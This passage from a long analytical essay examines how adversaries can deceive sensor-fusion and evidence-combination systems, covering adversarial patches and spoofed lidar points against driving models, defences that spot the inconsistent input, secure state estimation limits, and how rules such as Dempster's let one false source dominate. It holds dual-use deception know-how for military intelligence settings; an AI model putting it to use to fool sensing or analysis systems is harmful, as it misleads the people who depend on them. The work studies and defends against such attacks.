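The attack is limited because the adversary needs full knowledge of the model. The researchers designed the road patch for one scene in which the car stood still, and tested it on later frames from that scene. The patch's effect on BEVFusion-PKU almost vanished at ten metres. In the most realistic trial, they printed the patch, photographed three people near it and inserted the photographs into recorded driving data, leaving the lidar measurements unchanged. The average score for the three people fell from 0.672 to 0.217.

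A newer study suggests that reliance on cameras is common. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models that combine a camera with radar, two that detect objects and three that estimate depth. They disturbed one sensor at a time and did not tailor the disturbances to the models. The camera disturbances were seven kinds of blur and a distorting lens, and the radar disturbances were wrong distances, missing points and false points. The table compares the strongest vertical motion blur with radar distances that were wrong by 200 per cent, the most damaging radar disturbance for all five models. It gives relative changes because the camera and radar tests did not all start from the same clean scores.

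| Model | Measure | Camera blur | Radar distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection precision | −25% | −4% |
| CRN | Detection precision | −25% | −8% |
| RC-PDA (more accurate version) | Depth error | +175% | +21% |
| Cam&mmWave | Depth error | +412% | +13% |
| DORN | Depth error | +333% | +17% |

Even the weakest of three levels of blur multiplied Cam&mmWave's depth error by three and a half. By contrast, removing 70 per cent of the radar points cut the two detectors' precision by less than 3 per cent and increased the depth errors by no more than about 4 per cent.

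Zhou and colleagues explain the difference by how the models use radar. Camera images are dense and radar returns are sparse, so the models rely mainly on the image. Many also filter the radar points. An object detector may propose objects from the image, keep only the radar points that match a proposal, and give less weight to points with low confidence. This removes many false radar points but could also remove true ones. If the camera misses a vehicle, the vehicle's radar echo has no proposal to match, and the detector may discard the evidence that would have corrected the mistake.

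These numbers are not enough to conclude that radar is hard to deceive or that deceiving it is harmless. Blur strength and distance error have no common scale, so part of the gap may come from the settings chosen. Blurring an image is also closer to denial than to deception. The false radar points varied only in number, and points placed to agree with the camera, as Hallyburton and colleagues placed theirs in lidar data, might pass the same filters.

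### Training a model to find the inconsistent input

Those who defend fusion can reply that these models failed because nobody had trained them to compare their inputs. Yang and colleagues tried to correct this by adding a small "odd-one-out" network. It receives the features from all three inputs and gives four probabilities: p₁, p₂ and p₃ that the first, second or third input is the false one, and p₄ that all three are sound. The model also has four small fusion networks. The network e₁ combines everything except the first input, e₂ everything except the second, e₃ everything except the third, and e₄ uses all of them. The output is

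p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃ + p₄e₄.

If the odd-one-out network assigns a probability p₁ close to one that the first input is false, that input has almost no influence. An ordinary weighted sum cannot do this because its weights don't change with the inputs.

The researchers trained the system by repeatedly attacking its current version through each input in turn. They adjusted the odd-one-out network to identify the altered input, and the fusion networks to give the right answer despite the alteration. They left the encoders unchanged, so in the road-object model they trained only about 3 per cent of the parameters.

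The defence greatly improved performance under attack, even when the adversary had full knowledge of it. Average precision for cars rose from 2–14 to 85–90 under attack, but fell by three points on clean data. Correct actions in the kitchen videos rose from zero to 17–22 per cent, not far below a model that had only the two unaltered inputs. Kim and Ghosh's fusion layer, which was designed for random noise, scored below 10 on cars even after training against deliberate attacks. Much of the benefit seems to come from the odd-one-out network's ability to identify the false input, since a version that picked an input at random scored below 18.

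Detection worked best where the inputs overlapped most. The network classified attacked road scenes correctly 94 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the input, but managed only 73 to 89 per cent for attacked kitchen videos, where sound and motion often concern different things. It also misclassified a third of the clean kitchen videos, compared with about 4 per cent of clean road scenes. A false alarm does little harm in this design, because the system drops one good input and still has two. It would be more harmful for an analyst. If one report in a hundred is false, and a detector catches 95 per cent of false reports but wrongly flags 4 per cent of true ones, only about one alarm in five would point to a real deception.

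The method needs at least three inputs, and most of them must be uncorrupted. With only two, each differs from the other by the same amount, so the comparison can't identify the corrupted one. Zhou and colleagues make this point about cameras and radar, where a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not always which sensor is at fault. They suggest comparing each sensor's readings with a prediction based on earlier observations, but they have not tested this, and an adversary who changes a signal slowly might stay close to the prediction. With three inputs, an adversary who controls two can make the network discard the uncorrupted one, as with any majority rule. Yang and colleagues did not test attacks on several inputs at once. They also tested only particular attacks, so their results don't prove a limit on what any attack of a given size can do, as a certified defence would.

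### From cars to intelligence analysis

All five studies used public benchmark data, sometimes with simulations or small physical trials, and none tested an intelligence system. But any system that adds up weighted evidence without limiting each source's influence has the same weakness, whether the evidence comes from a camera or an intercept. An agency could test how much its system depends on each source by falsifying its own sources one at a time and measuring how far the output moves. High accuracy on unfalsified data doesn't show this dependence, and neither does a test with random noise.

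The attack that placed false lidar points in line with a real car probably has the closest counterpart in intelligence. Suppose a company of tanks is at the site, and a few radio operators imitate the headquarters of a full division. The photograph and the radar image confirm that there are tanks, but not which headquarters they report to. An automated system, or an analyst, could easily count the images as support for the false radio traffic. A deceiver who attaches a lie to something true needs to control only the sources that measure the false part. A general score for agreement would be misleading here, so the system would need to record what each source can confirm.

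Intelligence systems often combine finished findings from each source, while most of the models in these studies combine features. Combining findings should help, because disagreements between sources stay visible. Cheng and colleagues accept that their camera attack would affect only the camera's finding in such a system, and that the final result would depend on how much weight the camera has. But Apollo also processes its camera and lidar separately before combining the results, and false lidar points still made it brake. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the high weight Apollo gives to lidar. Analysts who do much of the combining themselves, as Maven's users seem to, can more easily notice a conflict between two detections than a missing detection. If a patch on a vehicle's roof keeps the imagery model from marking the vehicle, no detection appears on the screen to compare with the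 radio traffic.

Training a system to find the inconsistent source would be harder for intelligence analysis than for driving. The camera image and depth maps in the driving test covered the same scene, which gave the odd-one-out network a lot to compare. An intercept and a satellite photograph overlap much less, like the sound and motion in the kitchen videos, where detection was weakest. Yang and colleagues could also generate as many attacks as they needed, while an agency has few confirmed cases of deception to learn from and would have to invent most of its training examples. The detector might then work well only against deceptions its designers had imagined.

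Time can help both the analyst and the deceiver. A car has a fraction of a second to decide whether to brake, but an analyst with hours can order another satellite pass, ask how a report originated or wait to see whether the supposed tanks ever need fuel. The deceiver has to keep the lie consistent all the while, but can also use hours to prepare. Cheng and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to map where a model was sensitive and another three to design a patch. Their road patch worked in a stationary scene, and a fixed site under a satellite with a predictable orbit is similar. Scale is a greater obstacle, because the patch's effect depends on how many pixels it fills. In one test it filled 2,500. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, that would require a square patch 15 metres across, which is much larger than a tank and quite likely to attract attention.

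Secrecy protects against some of these attacks more than others. Cheng and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the complete model, which would be hard to obtain for a classified system. But partial knowledge may be enough. Yang and colleagues designed some attacks on the kitchen model without using either the fusion stage or the other two inputs, and accuracy on actions still fell below 1 per cent. They used the model's own encoders, so a military system built on a publicly available encoder could be exposed even if the rest of it stayed secret. The models they had trained to resist attacks did much better in this test. Secrecy offers the least protection against the method Hallyburton and colleagues used, which required no knowledge of the software. Secrecy would still make it harder for a deceiver to find out whether a false signal had worked and to adjust it. Some deceivers in intelligence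 operations have overcome that difficulty by monitoring how the target responds, as the British did when they intercepted German messages about the agents Britain controlled.

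## The view that protection depends on how many honest sensors remain

The odd-one-out network that Yang and colleagues trained needed at least three inputs, most of them uncorrupted. Control theorists, who study how to keep machines, vehicles and power grids in a desired condition, can state such requirements exactly. They call the problem secure state estimation, which means working out a system's true condition when an adversary can falsify the readings of some sensors in any way. Interest in it grew after Stuxnet, malware that attacked industrial control systems. The results partly support each of the other two views. One honest sensor can be enough to reveal that something is false, but recovering the truth takes more, and the number depends on what each sensor measures.

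### The model and the theorem

The state x is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as a vehicle's position and speed. Two equations describe how it changes and what the sensors report:

x(t+1) = Ax(t)
y(t) = Cx(t) + a(t).

The matrix A turns the state at one step into the state at the next, and C determines what each of the p sensors measures. The false part of the measurements, a(t), is always zero for an honest sensor and can have any size or pattern for a false one. At most s sensors are false. The model assumes that the same sensors stay false throughout the record and that the analyst knows an upper limit on s. The simplest version has no noise.

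Control theorists call a system observable if its sensors' readings over time determine its state. A vehicle moving along a straight road at constant speed is observable with a position sensor alone. Readings of 100 and 110 metres, one second apart, show that it started at 100 metres and moves at 10 metres per second. A speed sensor alone does not make the vehicle observable, because its readings would be the same wherever the vehicle was on the road.

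In *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) proved that, without noise, an analyst can recover a system's state exactly when up to s sensors are false if and only if the system stays observable after the removal of any 2s sensors, a property they call 2s-sparse observability. The number is 2s because the analyst doesn't know which sensors are false, so two different states could fit the same readings, each on the assumption that a different group of s sensors is false.

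The first of the proof's two halves assumes that the system passes the test. Suppose that two states, x and x′, could each explain the record with at most s false sensors. Together, the two explanations involve at most 2s false sensors. The remaining sensors, at least p − 2s of them, are honest under both explanations, so their readings fit both x and x′. By assumption, these sensors are enough to determine the state, so x and x′ are the same, and only one state can explain the record.

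For the second half, suppose the system fails the test. Then removing some set of 2s sensors makes two different states, x and x′, look identical to the remaining sensors. The removed sensors can be divided into two groups of s. If the true state is x, the adversary can make the first group report what it would have reported under x′, while the second group honestly reports x. The same readings would appear if the true state were x′ and the adversary had instead falsified the second group to match x. The remaining sensors give the same readings in both cases, so nobody can tell which state is true.

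No method can therefore guarantee recovery once the adversary may control half the sensors. If s is half of p, removing 2s sensors removes all of them, and a system with no sensors is not observable. The readings from one half of the sensors can be consistent with one state while those from the other half are consistent with another. An analyst can still choose between the two states using knowledge from outside the readings, for example that nobody could have tampered with a particular sensor.

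### Detecting a lie and identifying the false sensor

Detecting false readings takes fewer honest sensors than identifying which sensors produced them. False readings go undetected only if all the readings together fit some false state, in which case the honest sensors' readings fit both that state and the true one. This cannot happen if the honest sensors are enough to determine the state. A system can therefore detect false readings from up to s sensors if it stays observable after any s are removed, whereas identifying the false sensors requires it to stay observable after any 2s are removed. *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) relies on the weaker condition to design a check that detects false readings while the data stay encrypted, which might interest agencies that are reluctant to show each other their sources.

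*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) explains the difference by comparing sensors to error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. In the simplest code, the sender transmits every binary digit three times, so 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. If one digit flips and the receiver gets 010, a majority vote restores the 0. If two flip and the receiver gets 110, the receiver can still see that something went wrong, but the vote gives 1 instead of 0.

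Three position sensors work the same way. If an adversary makes two of them report the same false position, the third sensor's reading conflicts with theirs, but a majority rule rejects the honest reading. The table gives the limits when every sensor could answer the question alone and none is noisy.

| Sensors that could settle the question | Most false sensors that still leave a contradiction | Most false sensors that an analyst can always identify |
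|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 3 |

The middle column gives the strongest case for corroboration, because a single honest source contradicts any number of false ones. But the contradiction shows only that at least one source is wrong, not which one. If no more than one source is false, a third honest source is enough to settle a disagreement between two others.

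### Two position sensors and a speed sensor

The vehicle on the road now has two position sensors and one speed sensor, and an adversary adds 50 metres to every reading from the second position sensor. Over three seconds, the first position sensor reads 100, 110 and 120 metres, the second reads 150, 160 and 170 metres, and the speed sensor reads 10 metres per second each time.

The two position sensors give different readings, so the analyst knows that one of them is false. Either the vehicle started at 100 metres and the second sensor reads 50 metres too high, or it started at 150 metres and the first reads 50 metres too low. The speed sensor is honest but reads 10 in both cases, so the analyst cannot tell which position sensor is false, even though two of the three sensors are honest.

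The theorem gives the same result. Removing any one sensor leaves at least one position sensor, and the system is still observable, so the analyst can always detect one false sensor. Removing both position sensors leaves only speed, so the system fails the test for 2s = 2 and the analyst cannot always identify which sensor is false.

A less careful deception is easier to detect with the same three sensors. Suppose the second position sensor reads 150, 163 and 176 metres. These readings imply a speed of 13, which contradicts the speed sensor, while the first position sensor's readings agree with the speed sensor. If only one sensor is false, it must be the second position sensor. An adversary who understands the system will therefore shift all the position readings by the same amount instead.

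*Sparsity in control problems*, a survey by Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026), reports a 2026 result showing that, for many systems, knowing that a lie is constant is not enough to subtract it. If the matrix A has an eigenvalue of 1, which means that some difference between two states persists unchanged from step to step, an analyst cannot in general separate a constant lie from the state without also limiting how many sensors may be false. The vehicle is such a system. If it had started 50 metres further along, every later position would also be 50 metres further along, which is the same pattern that the lie produces. According to the survey, several practical systems have this property, including a standard test model of a power grid. A parked tank has it too, because its position does not change.

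### Only sources that bear on the disputed fact count

An equivalent version of the theorem, which Ballotta and colleagues take from Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, makes it easier to see which sensors help. Protection against s false sensors requires that, for any two different states, more than 2s sensors respond differently to them. Only two sensors respond differently to a vehicle at 100 metres and the same vehicle at 150 metres moving at the same speed, but protection against one false sensor requires three. A third position sensor would solve the problem, but even ten more speed sensors would not, because they would respond identically to both states.

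Even when a majority of sensors are honest, the analyst may be unable to identify the true state. Mishra and colleagues give an example with five sensors, two of which the adversary controls. Sensor 1 reads the same under either of two possible states, while the other four would each read differently. Sensors 2 and 3 match one state, and sensors 4 and 5 match the other. Three sensors are honest, but one of them is sensor 1, which can't distinguish the states. The other four are evenly split, so the analyst can't tell which pair is honest.

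The same count applies when radio operators make a real company of tanks sound like a division. The analyst cannot use the photograph or the radar image to check the unit's size. If only the radio traffic and a prisoner's statement provide evidence of it, the analyst has two sources rather than four, and can detect one lie but cannot tell which source is false.

A sensor can also provide information about something it doesn't measure directly. *Fast state estimation under sensor attacks* (An and Yang, 2020) examines a model of an F-16 with one sensor for the angle at which the wing meets the air and another for how fast the nose pitches up or down. The two quantities influence each other, so following either sensor over time is enough to work out the whole state. The same was true of each of four sensors in a model of a Boeing 747, including one that measured airspeed. An intelligence analyst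 can look for similar connections. For example, a source on fuel deliveries can help show whether tanks are real, because dummies don't need fuel.

By the same count, denial, which blinds a sensor, does less harm than deception. The analyst can exclude a sensor known to be blind before comparing the rest. If m sensors bear on a question, d of them are blind and s are false, the analyst can recover the truth as long as m − d is greater than 2s. Each false sensor therefore does as much harm as two blind ones. With seven sources, the analyst can tolerate three false ones in clear weather, but only two if cloud blinds one or two of the seven.

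### How a computer recovers the state

The simplest method is to try every possibility. If p is 10 and s is 3, a computer can take each of the 120 groups of seven sensors and check whether one state fits all their readings. Each group contains at least four honest sensors, and if the system passes the theorem's test, any four are enough to determine the state. If one state fits all seven sensors' readings, it must therefore be the true one. A designer can check in advance whether the system passes by testing all 210 groups of four.

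The number of groups grows quickly, from 3,003 for 15 sensors with 5 false to about 30 million for 30 sensors with 10 false. Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues (2019), in *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks*, note that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

*Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2014) describes a more efficient search, which uses each failed guess to rule out others. A satisfiability solver, a program that looks for yes-or-no answers that obey a list of logical rules, guesses which sensors are false. A second program then checks whether a single state fits all the other sensors. If none does, it looks for a small group of sensors that contradict each other and adds the rule that at least one of them is false. The solver then guesses again.

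Contradictions among fewer sensors save more work. With 10 sensors, 3 of them false, finding that seven sensors cannot all be honest eliminates only one of the 120 possible sets of false sensors. A contradiction among five sensors eliminates 10, and one between two sensors eliminates 56. In simulations, some with 60 sensors, using contradictions this way cut the average number of guesses by a factor of about 50. The factor rose to 75 when the solver also looked for groups of sensors that agreed well enough to be considered honest. An earlier method, which replaces the count of false sensors with an approximation that is easier to minimise, was slower than the solver and gave wrong answers in several tests.

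Mishra and colleagues tested a search of this kind on noisy data. They simulated a random system with 20 quantities to estimate and five sensors, two of which they corrupted with random signals. They ran a separate estimate for each of the ten possible groups of three sensors and checked whether the group's readings stayed as close to its estimate as noise alone would allow. Only the group of three honest sensors passed. A second experiment used up to 15 sensors, a third of them corrupted. With 15 sensors, a satisfiability solver found a sound group about ten times faster than a search of every group.

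The first result is less impressive than it looks because the conditions were favourable. With two of five sensors false, the theorem requires that each sensor on its own be able to reveal all 20 quantities over time. Randomly generated systems usually meet this requirement because every quantity in them influences every other. Few intelligence sources could meet it. Photographs of a field, for example, reveal little about a headquarters twenty kilometres away, even if they are taken over a long period.

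Shoukry and colleagues simulated a small ground vehicle driving around a square with five-metre sides, using a satellite navigation receiver for position and two sensors on its motors for speed. The simulated attacker alternated between the two speed sensors, using random noise, then a sudden jump followed by a steady rise, and finally a replay of earlier readings. The software identified the false sensor each time and kept the vehicle on course. But the vehicle had only one source of position. If the attacker had shifted the navigation signal by a constant amount from the start, the speed readings would still have matched the changes in reported position, and the software would not have detected the false position.

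### What noise does to the guarantee

Noisy sensors normally disagree slightly, so an adversary can hide a small false reading among the disagreements. Exact recovery can then no longer be guaranteed, but the error can still be bounded.

Suppose three position sensors are each accurate to within 5 metres when honest, and at most one is false. The analyst accepts any position within 5 metres of at least two readings. At least one of those readings is honest and so lies within 5 metres of the truth, which means the accepted position is at most 10 metres off. The adversary can at most double the largest possible error, however large the lie. A plain average has no such limit, because a false reading 3,000 metres too high would move it by 1,000 metres.

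Shoukry and colleagues proved a general limit of this kind. Any lie that is large enough compared with the noise leads to a contradiction, and the damage from smaller lies is proportional to the noise, but the multiplier can be large. In An and Yang's version of the limit, the noise is divided by a number that measures how clearly the sensors left after removing 2s of them can distinguish one state from another. If they can barely do so, that number is close to zero and the limit is too loose to be useful. This also weakens the F-16 example. One of the three quantities in that model affects the other two only slightly, so estimating it from either sensor alone would greatly magnify any noise.

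Mishra and colleagues studied noise that follows a bell curve and therefore has no maximum. With a long enough record, their method very probably does about as well as the least informative group of p − s honest sensors would do alone. No method can guarantee more, because the adversary might take over the most informative sensors and make them report only zeros. The need for a long record seriously limits the method's use in intelligence work, where an analyst may have three satellite passes, whereas a car's sensors can provide thousands of readings in a minute.

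The best recent extension, *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026), gives a condition under which the error during an attack stays below the limit for normal operation, whatever the attacker does. If a system doesn't meet such a condition, any safety margin based on normal noise is unsafe during an attack. With the three position sensors, for example, the error is at most 5 metres in normal operation but can reach 10 during an attack, so a machine that keeps 6 metres away from obstacles is safe only in normal operation. The designer can widen the margin, though this reduces performance somewhat. The paper also proposes a way of estimating the state that reduces the attack's effect.

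### What the theory takes for granted

The analyst must set an upper limit on the number of false sensors but cannot tell from the readings whether that limit is right. Suppose that four of five otherwise reliable sources report tanks and the fifth reports an empty field. With a limit of two, the conclusion is that the tanks are there. If the adversary controls all four, that conclusion is wrong, and the method labels the only honest source as false. It would be safer to report that the tanks are there unless at least four of the five sources are false. A commander can then consider whether this opponent could have corrupted that many. Rules that weigh sources by degrees of belief when combining evidence need some similar assumption.

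The assumption that the false sensors stay the same also suits machines better than intelligence. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues defend it by arguing that taking over another sensor usually takes much longer than the system needs to change. But a deceiver could fool the satellite one week and the radio intercepts the next over a month of reporting. The theorem still holds if s is the number of sources the deceiver fooled at any point in the month, but that may be more than half of all the sources.

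The proof depends only on whether two states would produce the same readings, and Mishra and colleagues point out that it works for any noiseless system, linear or not. The calculations and the limits on error do rely on linear equations, and both the survey by Ballotta and colleagues and *Peak Bounds* leave the extension to nonlinear systems for future work. Analysts also often lack a reliable equation for how an enemy force will behave. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues partly address this with a version of the theorem in which an adversary also falsifies some of the commands that drive the system. The enemy's decisions could be treated as those unknown commands. The sensor readings must then be enough to determine the state even when the commands are unknown. This condition is stricter, but a position sensor on a vehicle still meets it if the driver can change speed at will.

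The most doubtful assumption is that the deceiver cannot reach more than s sensors. Ballotta and colleagues justify it by the distance between sensors and the attacker's limited resources. This is reasonable if the attacker has to visit each sensor separately. But according to Shoukry and colleagues, an attacker can falsify a reading by spoofing the sensor or by altering the data on the network or in the processing software. An attacker who broke into the computer that collects the readings could falsify those of all ten sensors at once, and so could one who exploited a weakness in a single AI model that interprets them all.

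## Does the rule for combining evidence limit one false source?

The guarantees of secure state estimation depend on a limit on the number of false sensors. Many fusion systems set no such limit. In these systems, each source assigns a degree of belief to each possible answer, and a fixed rule combines them. Some rules let a single false source completely control the result, while others barely let it change the result. A demanding way to compare the rules is to give the false source access to every other report and have it send whatever does the most harm.

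### Multiplying, averaging and taking the median

Suppose a unit is at the site and three sources each report a probability that it is there. Two are honest and report 90 per cent. An adversary controls the third and wants to hide the unit.

If the reports are independent and the starting probability is one half, Bayes's rule multiplies the odds from each report. The two honest reports, with odds of 9 each, give combined odds of 81, or a probability of 98.8 per cent. If the false source reports 0.1 per cent, the combined odds fall to about 0.08, or 7.5 per cent. If it reports zero, the result is zero, however many honest sources disagree. Geometric pooling averages the logarithms of the odds, which reduces the effect of one extreme report. It gives 30 per cent when the false source reports 0.1 per cent, but a report of zero still makes the result zero.

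A plain average caps each source's influence, so here it can fall no lower than (90 + 90 + 0)/3 = 60 per cent. The median, the middle report, stays at 90 per cent whatever the false source sends. A trimmed mean works in a similar way, dropping the k highest and k lowest reports and averaging the rest.

An adversary who controls one source can still shift the median. If the two honest sources report 90 and 60 per cent, an adversary who sees both reports can put the median anywhere between them. But as long as false sources are a minority, the median stays within the range of the honest reports.

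### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's example

Dempster-Shafer theory, which dates from the 1960s and 1970s, lets a source leave part of its belief uncommitted. The source divides a total of 1 among the possible answers and sets of answers, and each share is called a belief mass, written m. A radar image with heavy interference might yield 0.5 for "unit", 0.1 for "no unit" and 0.4 for "either". The 0.4 represents ignorance, so belief in a unit could be as low as 0.5 or as high as 0.9.

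To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from the first by each mass from the second and assigns the product to whatever the two answers have in common. "Unit" and "either" have "unit" in common. "Unit" and "no unit" have nothing in common, and the sum of all such products is the conflict, K. The rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest:

m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) for every B and C whose overlap is A] / (1 − K).

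If no source leaves any belief uncommitted, this is the same calculation as multiplying odds from an even start.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published the best-known objection to the rule in the 1980s. The *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Neutrosophy* give a version in which two doctors disagree about a patient. One assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. They overlap only on the tumour, which gets a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rest is conflict, so K = 0.9999. Dividing the product by 1 − K gives the tumour a final mass of 0.0001/0.0001 = 1, so the rule treats as certain a diagnosis that both doctors thought very unlikely.

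The size of the numbers hardly matters. If each doctor had given 0.6 to the favoured diagnosis and 0.4 to the tumour, the tumour would still get a mass of 1. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) calls this independence from the inputs even harder to accept than Zadeh's original result.

A deceiver could exploit this while giving the false conclusion very little support. Suppose an honest image model gives 0.99 to tanks, 0.01 to lorries and nothing to an empty field. If a false source reports 0.99 for an empty field, 0.01 for lorries and nothing for tanks, the system gives lorries a value of 1, which means complete certainty.

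### One source with a veto

When there are only two possible answers, the same weakness lets any one source rule out an answer that the others support. For example, if two honest sources each give 0.9 to the unit being there and 0.1 to it not being there, a false source that gives 1 to it not being there overrides them both.

Combining the two honest sources first gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for A and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for B. Dividing by the sum, 0.82, turns these into 0.988 and 0.012. The false source then multiplies A by 0 and B by 1, so A falls to 0 and rescaling raises B from 0.012 to 1. The result would be the same with ten honest sources. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination and the Foundations* calls this a source's "dictatorial power".

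The usual remedy is discounting. If a designer considers a source 80 per cent reliable, the system multiplies its masses by 0.8 and assigns the remaining 0.2 to "either". The false source now gives B 0.8 and "either" 0.2, and the calculation becomes

A: 0.988 × 0.2 = 0.198
B: 0.012 × (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.012
K: 0.988 × 0.8 = 0.790.

Dividing by 1 − K = 0.210 gives A about 0.94. In general, a source with reliability r can multiply the odds against the truth by at most 1/(1 − r), which is 5 at 80 per cent reliability and 100 at 99 per cent. The factors for separate sources multiply, so two false sources at 80 per cent can shift the odds by a factor of up to 25.

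The figure of 0.94 depends on the designer knowing which source to discount. If the designer doesn't know and discounts all three to 80 per cent, the honest reports count for less too, and A comes out at 0.67, which is still much better than zero.

### What to do with the conflict

*Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the proposed repairs into those that change the combination rule and those that adjust the sources before combining them. Yager's 1987 rule is the first kind. It assigns the conflicting belief to "any answer" instead of discarding it. In Zadeh's example, this leaves 0.9999 of the belief unresolved, which is cautious but not very informative.

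Proportional conflict redistribution returns each piece of conflict to the answers that caused it. For two sources and two answers, the formula in *Introduction of Over/Under/Off Masses* (2026) reduces to

m(A) = m₁(A)m₂(A) + m₁(A)²m₂(B)/[m₁(A) + m₂(B)] + m₂(A)²m₁(B)/[m₂(A) + m₁(B)].

For example, if one source assigns 0.9 to A and the other assigns 1 to B, the conflict of 0.9 goes to A and B in the ratio 0.9 to 1. In Zadeh's example, meningitis and concussion each receive almost exactly half of the belief.

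Murphy's method, from 2000, averages the masses of all n sources and then uses Dempster's rule to combine the average with itself n − 1 times. The averages for the site are 0.6 and 0.4. Cubing them gives 0.216 and 0.064, so A receives 0.216/0.280 = 0.77.

Every rule in the table combines the same three sources, with the false source last. Rules that need a starting point begin at even odds, and any unresolved belief is split equally between the two answers.

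| Rule | Probability of a unit if the third source also reports 90% | Probability if the third source sends its most harmful report |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying odds, or Dempster's rule | 99.9% | 0% |
| Dempster's rule, all sources discounted to 80% | 98% | 69% |
| Yager's rule | 94% | 41% |
| Proportional redistribution | 99% | 48% |
| Murphy's method | 99.9% | 77% |
| Average | 90% | 60% |
| Median | 90% | 90% |

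In this example, Murphy's method keeps nearly all the benefit of agreement and withstands the false report, but its result falls on the same side of 50 per cent as the plain average. If the honest sources report only 70 per cent each, a false report of zero pulls the average down to 47 per cent, and Murphy's method lowers that further to 40. The median would remain at 70.

The results of Yager's rule and the two-source redistribution formula depend on the order of the reports. If the false source comes first, Yager's rule gives 86 per cent instead of 41, and redistribution gives 73 instead of 48. An adversary therefore gains by reporting last. Redistribution avoids this problem if it divides each conflict among all three sources at once. It then gives 60 per cent, about the same as averaging.

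### How good a trimmed mean can be

Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, studied almost exactly the test used here. Each of n experts reports "high" or "low", and up to k of them are adversaries who know the truth, see the honest reports and can collude. The honest experts are equally accurate, but their errors may be correlated in ways the rule's designer doesn't know. Guo and Kong looked for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the extra error compared with someone who knows the correlations and sees only the honest reports.

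When the penalty for an error is proportional to its size and the share of adversaries is not too large, the best rule is the trimmed mean that drops the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest. The regret depends on the adversaries' share of the experts, γ, so recruiting more experts does not help if the same fraction of them is false. The part of the regret due to the adversaries grows roughly as γ/(1 − 2γ), which is 0.125 when a tenth of the experts are false and 2 when four tenths are.

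Even the best rule leaves adversaries some influence. Suppose that two of ten experts are adversaries and the eight honest ones split five to three in favour of "high". The trimmed mean for "high" is 50 per cent if both adversaries report "low" and 83 per cent if both report "high".

Guo and Kong also tested their rules on groups of image classifiers. The rule designed for a squared penalty clearly outperformed voting and averaging. For the proportional penalty, a simple majority vote also did well. They found that the guarantees weaken in more general settings, where a small group of adversaries can do serious damage. This matters for intelligence because a satellite image and a social media post are not equally accurate reports on the same question.

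### When a network becomes worthless

Research on Byzantine sensors asks how many an adversary must control before the fused decision is useless. In the basic model, many similar sensors each send a single yes or no to a fusion centre. An honest sensor reports "yes" with probability P_d when a target is present and P_f when it is absent. A controlled sensor reverses its finding. If a fraction α of the sensors are controlled, the difference between the two rates of "yes" is

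(1 − 2α)(P_d − P_f).

At α = 0.5 the difference is zero, so the fusion centre receives the same mixture of reports whether or not there is a target, and no rule can do better than a guess from prior knowledge. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) proves that one half is the smallest fraction of controlled sensors that can make the reports useless to the centre. If the controlled sensors change only some of their findings, the adversary must control more sensors. *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2014) gives the required fraction as 1/(P₁₀ + P₀₁), where P₁₀ is the probability of changing a "no" to a "yes" and P₀₁ is the probability of changing a "yes" to a "no".

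Performance suffers well before that point. If honest sensors detect 80 per cent of targets and raise false alarms 20 per cent of the time, an attacker who controls 40 per cent of the network's sensors can narrow the rates of "yes" reports to 56 per cent when a target is present and 44 per cent when it is not. The network then needs nearly 40 times as many sensors for the same certainty.

The threshold of one half applies to votes, which limit what each sensor can say. When sensors send numbers and the centre adds them up, fewer false ones are enough, as *Consensus based Detection in the Presence of Data Falsification Attacks* (2015) shows. Suppose that a target raises each honest reading by s on average, and that N₁ of N equally weighted sensors are false. They raise their readings by Δ when there is no target and lower them by Δ when there is one. The average reading becomes the same in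 both cases when

Δ = (N/N₁) × s/2.

One false sensor among twenty can therefore hide the target completely by shifting its readings by ten times the signal.

A shift that large should be easy to notice, and a simple defence is to ignore readings beyond a set limit. The attacker can respond by staying just inside it. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) treats the defender's choice of limit and the attacker's choice of how large a lie to tell as a game. In one setting with twenty sensors and best play on both sides, doubling the share of sensors under attack from a tenth to a fifth raised the attacker's payoff about sixfold, from 0.018 to 0.110.

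### Rules tested against deliberate liars

Many tests of evidence fusion use random errors. Li and colleagues, for example, tested the robustness of their method with noisy data and noisy labels. The method weights sources by their past performance in similar situations, and removing these weights lowered one measure of accuracy by about 5 per cent on ordinary data sets. The tests don't show what happens when a source deliberately builds a good record so that its false reports will be trusted.

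Abasıkeleş-Turgut (2026), in *IPEK*, simulated that kind of deception with 150 vehicles that warned each other of road hazards and rated each other's reports. A central authority combined the ratings and expelled vehicles it distrusted. The attackers reported minor events truthfully and denied serious ones. In the harder tests, they also gave honest vehicles the lowest possible rating and each other the highest.

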